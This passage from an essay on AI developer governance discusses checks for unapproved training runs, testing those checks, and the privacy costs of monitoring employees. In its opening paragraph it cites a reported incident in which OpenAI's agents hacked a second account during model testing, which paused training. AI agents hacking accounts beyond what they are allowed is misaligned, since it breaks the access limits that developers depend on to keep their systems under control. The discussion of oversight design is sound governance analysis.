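Acting late is also disruptive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Stopping a single test on 27 June would certainly have been less disruptive, though one incident is not enough to establish that earlier checks would have been less disruptive overall.

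Companies also find it hard to keep running a check that never finds anything. Anthropic used to examine samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. It stopped doing so routinely because the process caught nothing that its other reviews had missed. That may have been sensible for training data, but a check for hidden training runs should find nothing in most years if the staff are honest, so its results alone cannot show whether it works. The developer could test it by occasionally starting an unapproved run, with the board's knowledge, and timing how long the staff take to find it.

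How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on what the company reads. A log of jobs on the company's own chips contains little about anyone's private life. Searching employees' messages for suspicious behaviour is far more intrusive, and mistakes would be common. A program that wrongly flagged half a per cent of 4,000 employees each month would put 20 innocent people under suspicion each time. Employees who know that software scans everything they write may also hesitate to report a concern, particularly if the same software could be used to identify who sent an anonymous complaint.

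A developer can limit the damage by checking chip use first. The accountants look for chip-hours without a proper approval, and if they find any, someone examines the job's code or asks its owner about it. Reading the owner's messages should require a specific reason and the consent of someone outside the owner's management, such as the company's lawyers. An employee who has only mistyped a project code can then explain the mistake in a few minutes, without anyone opening their email.
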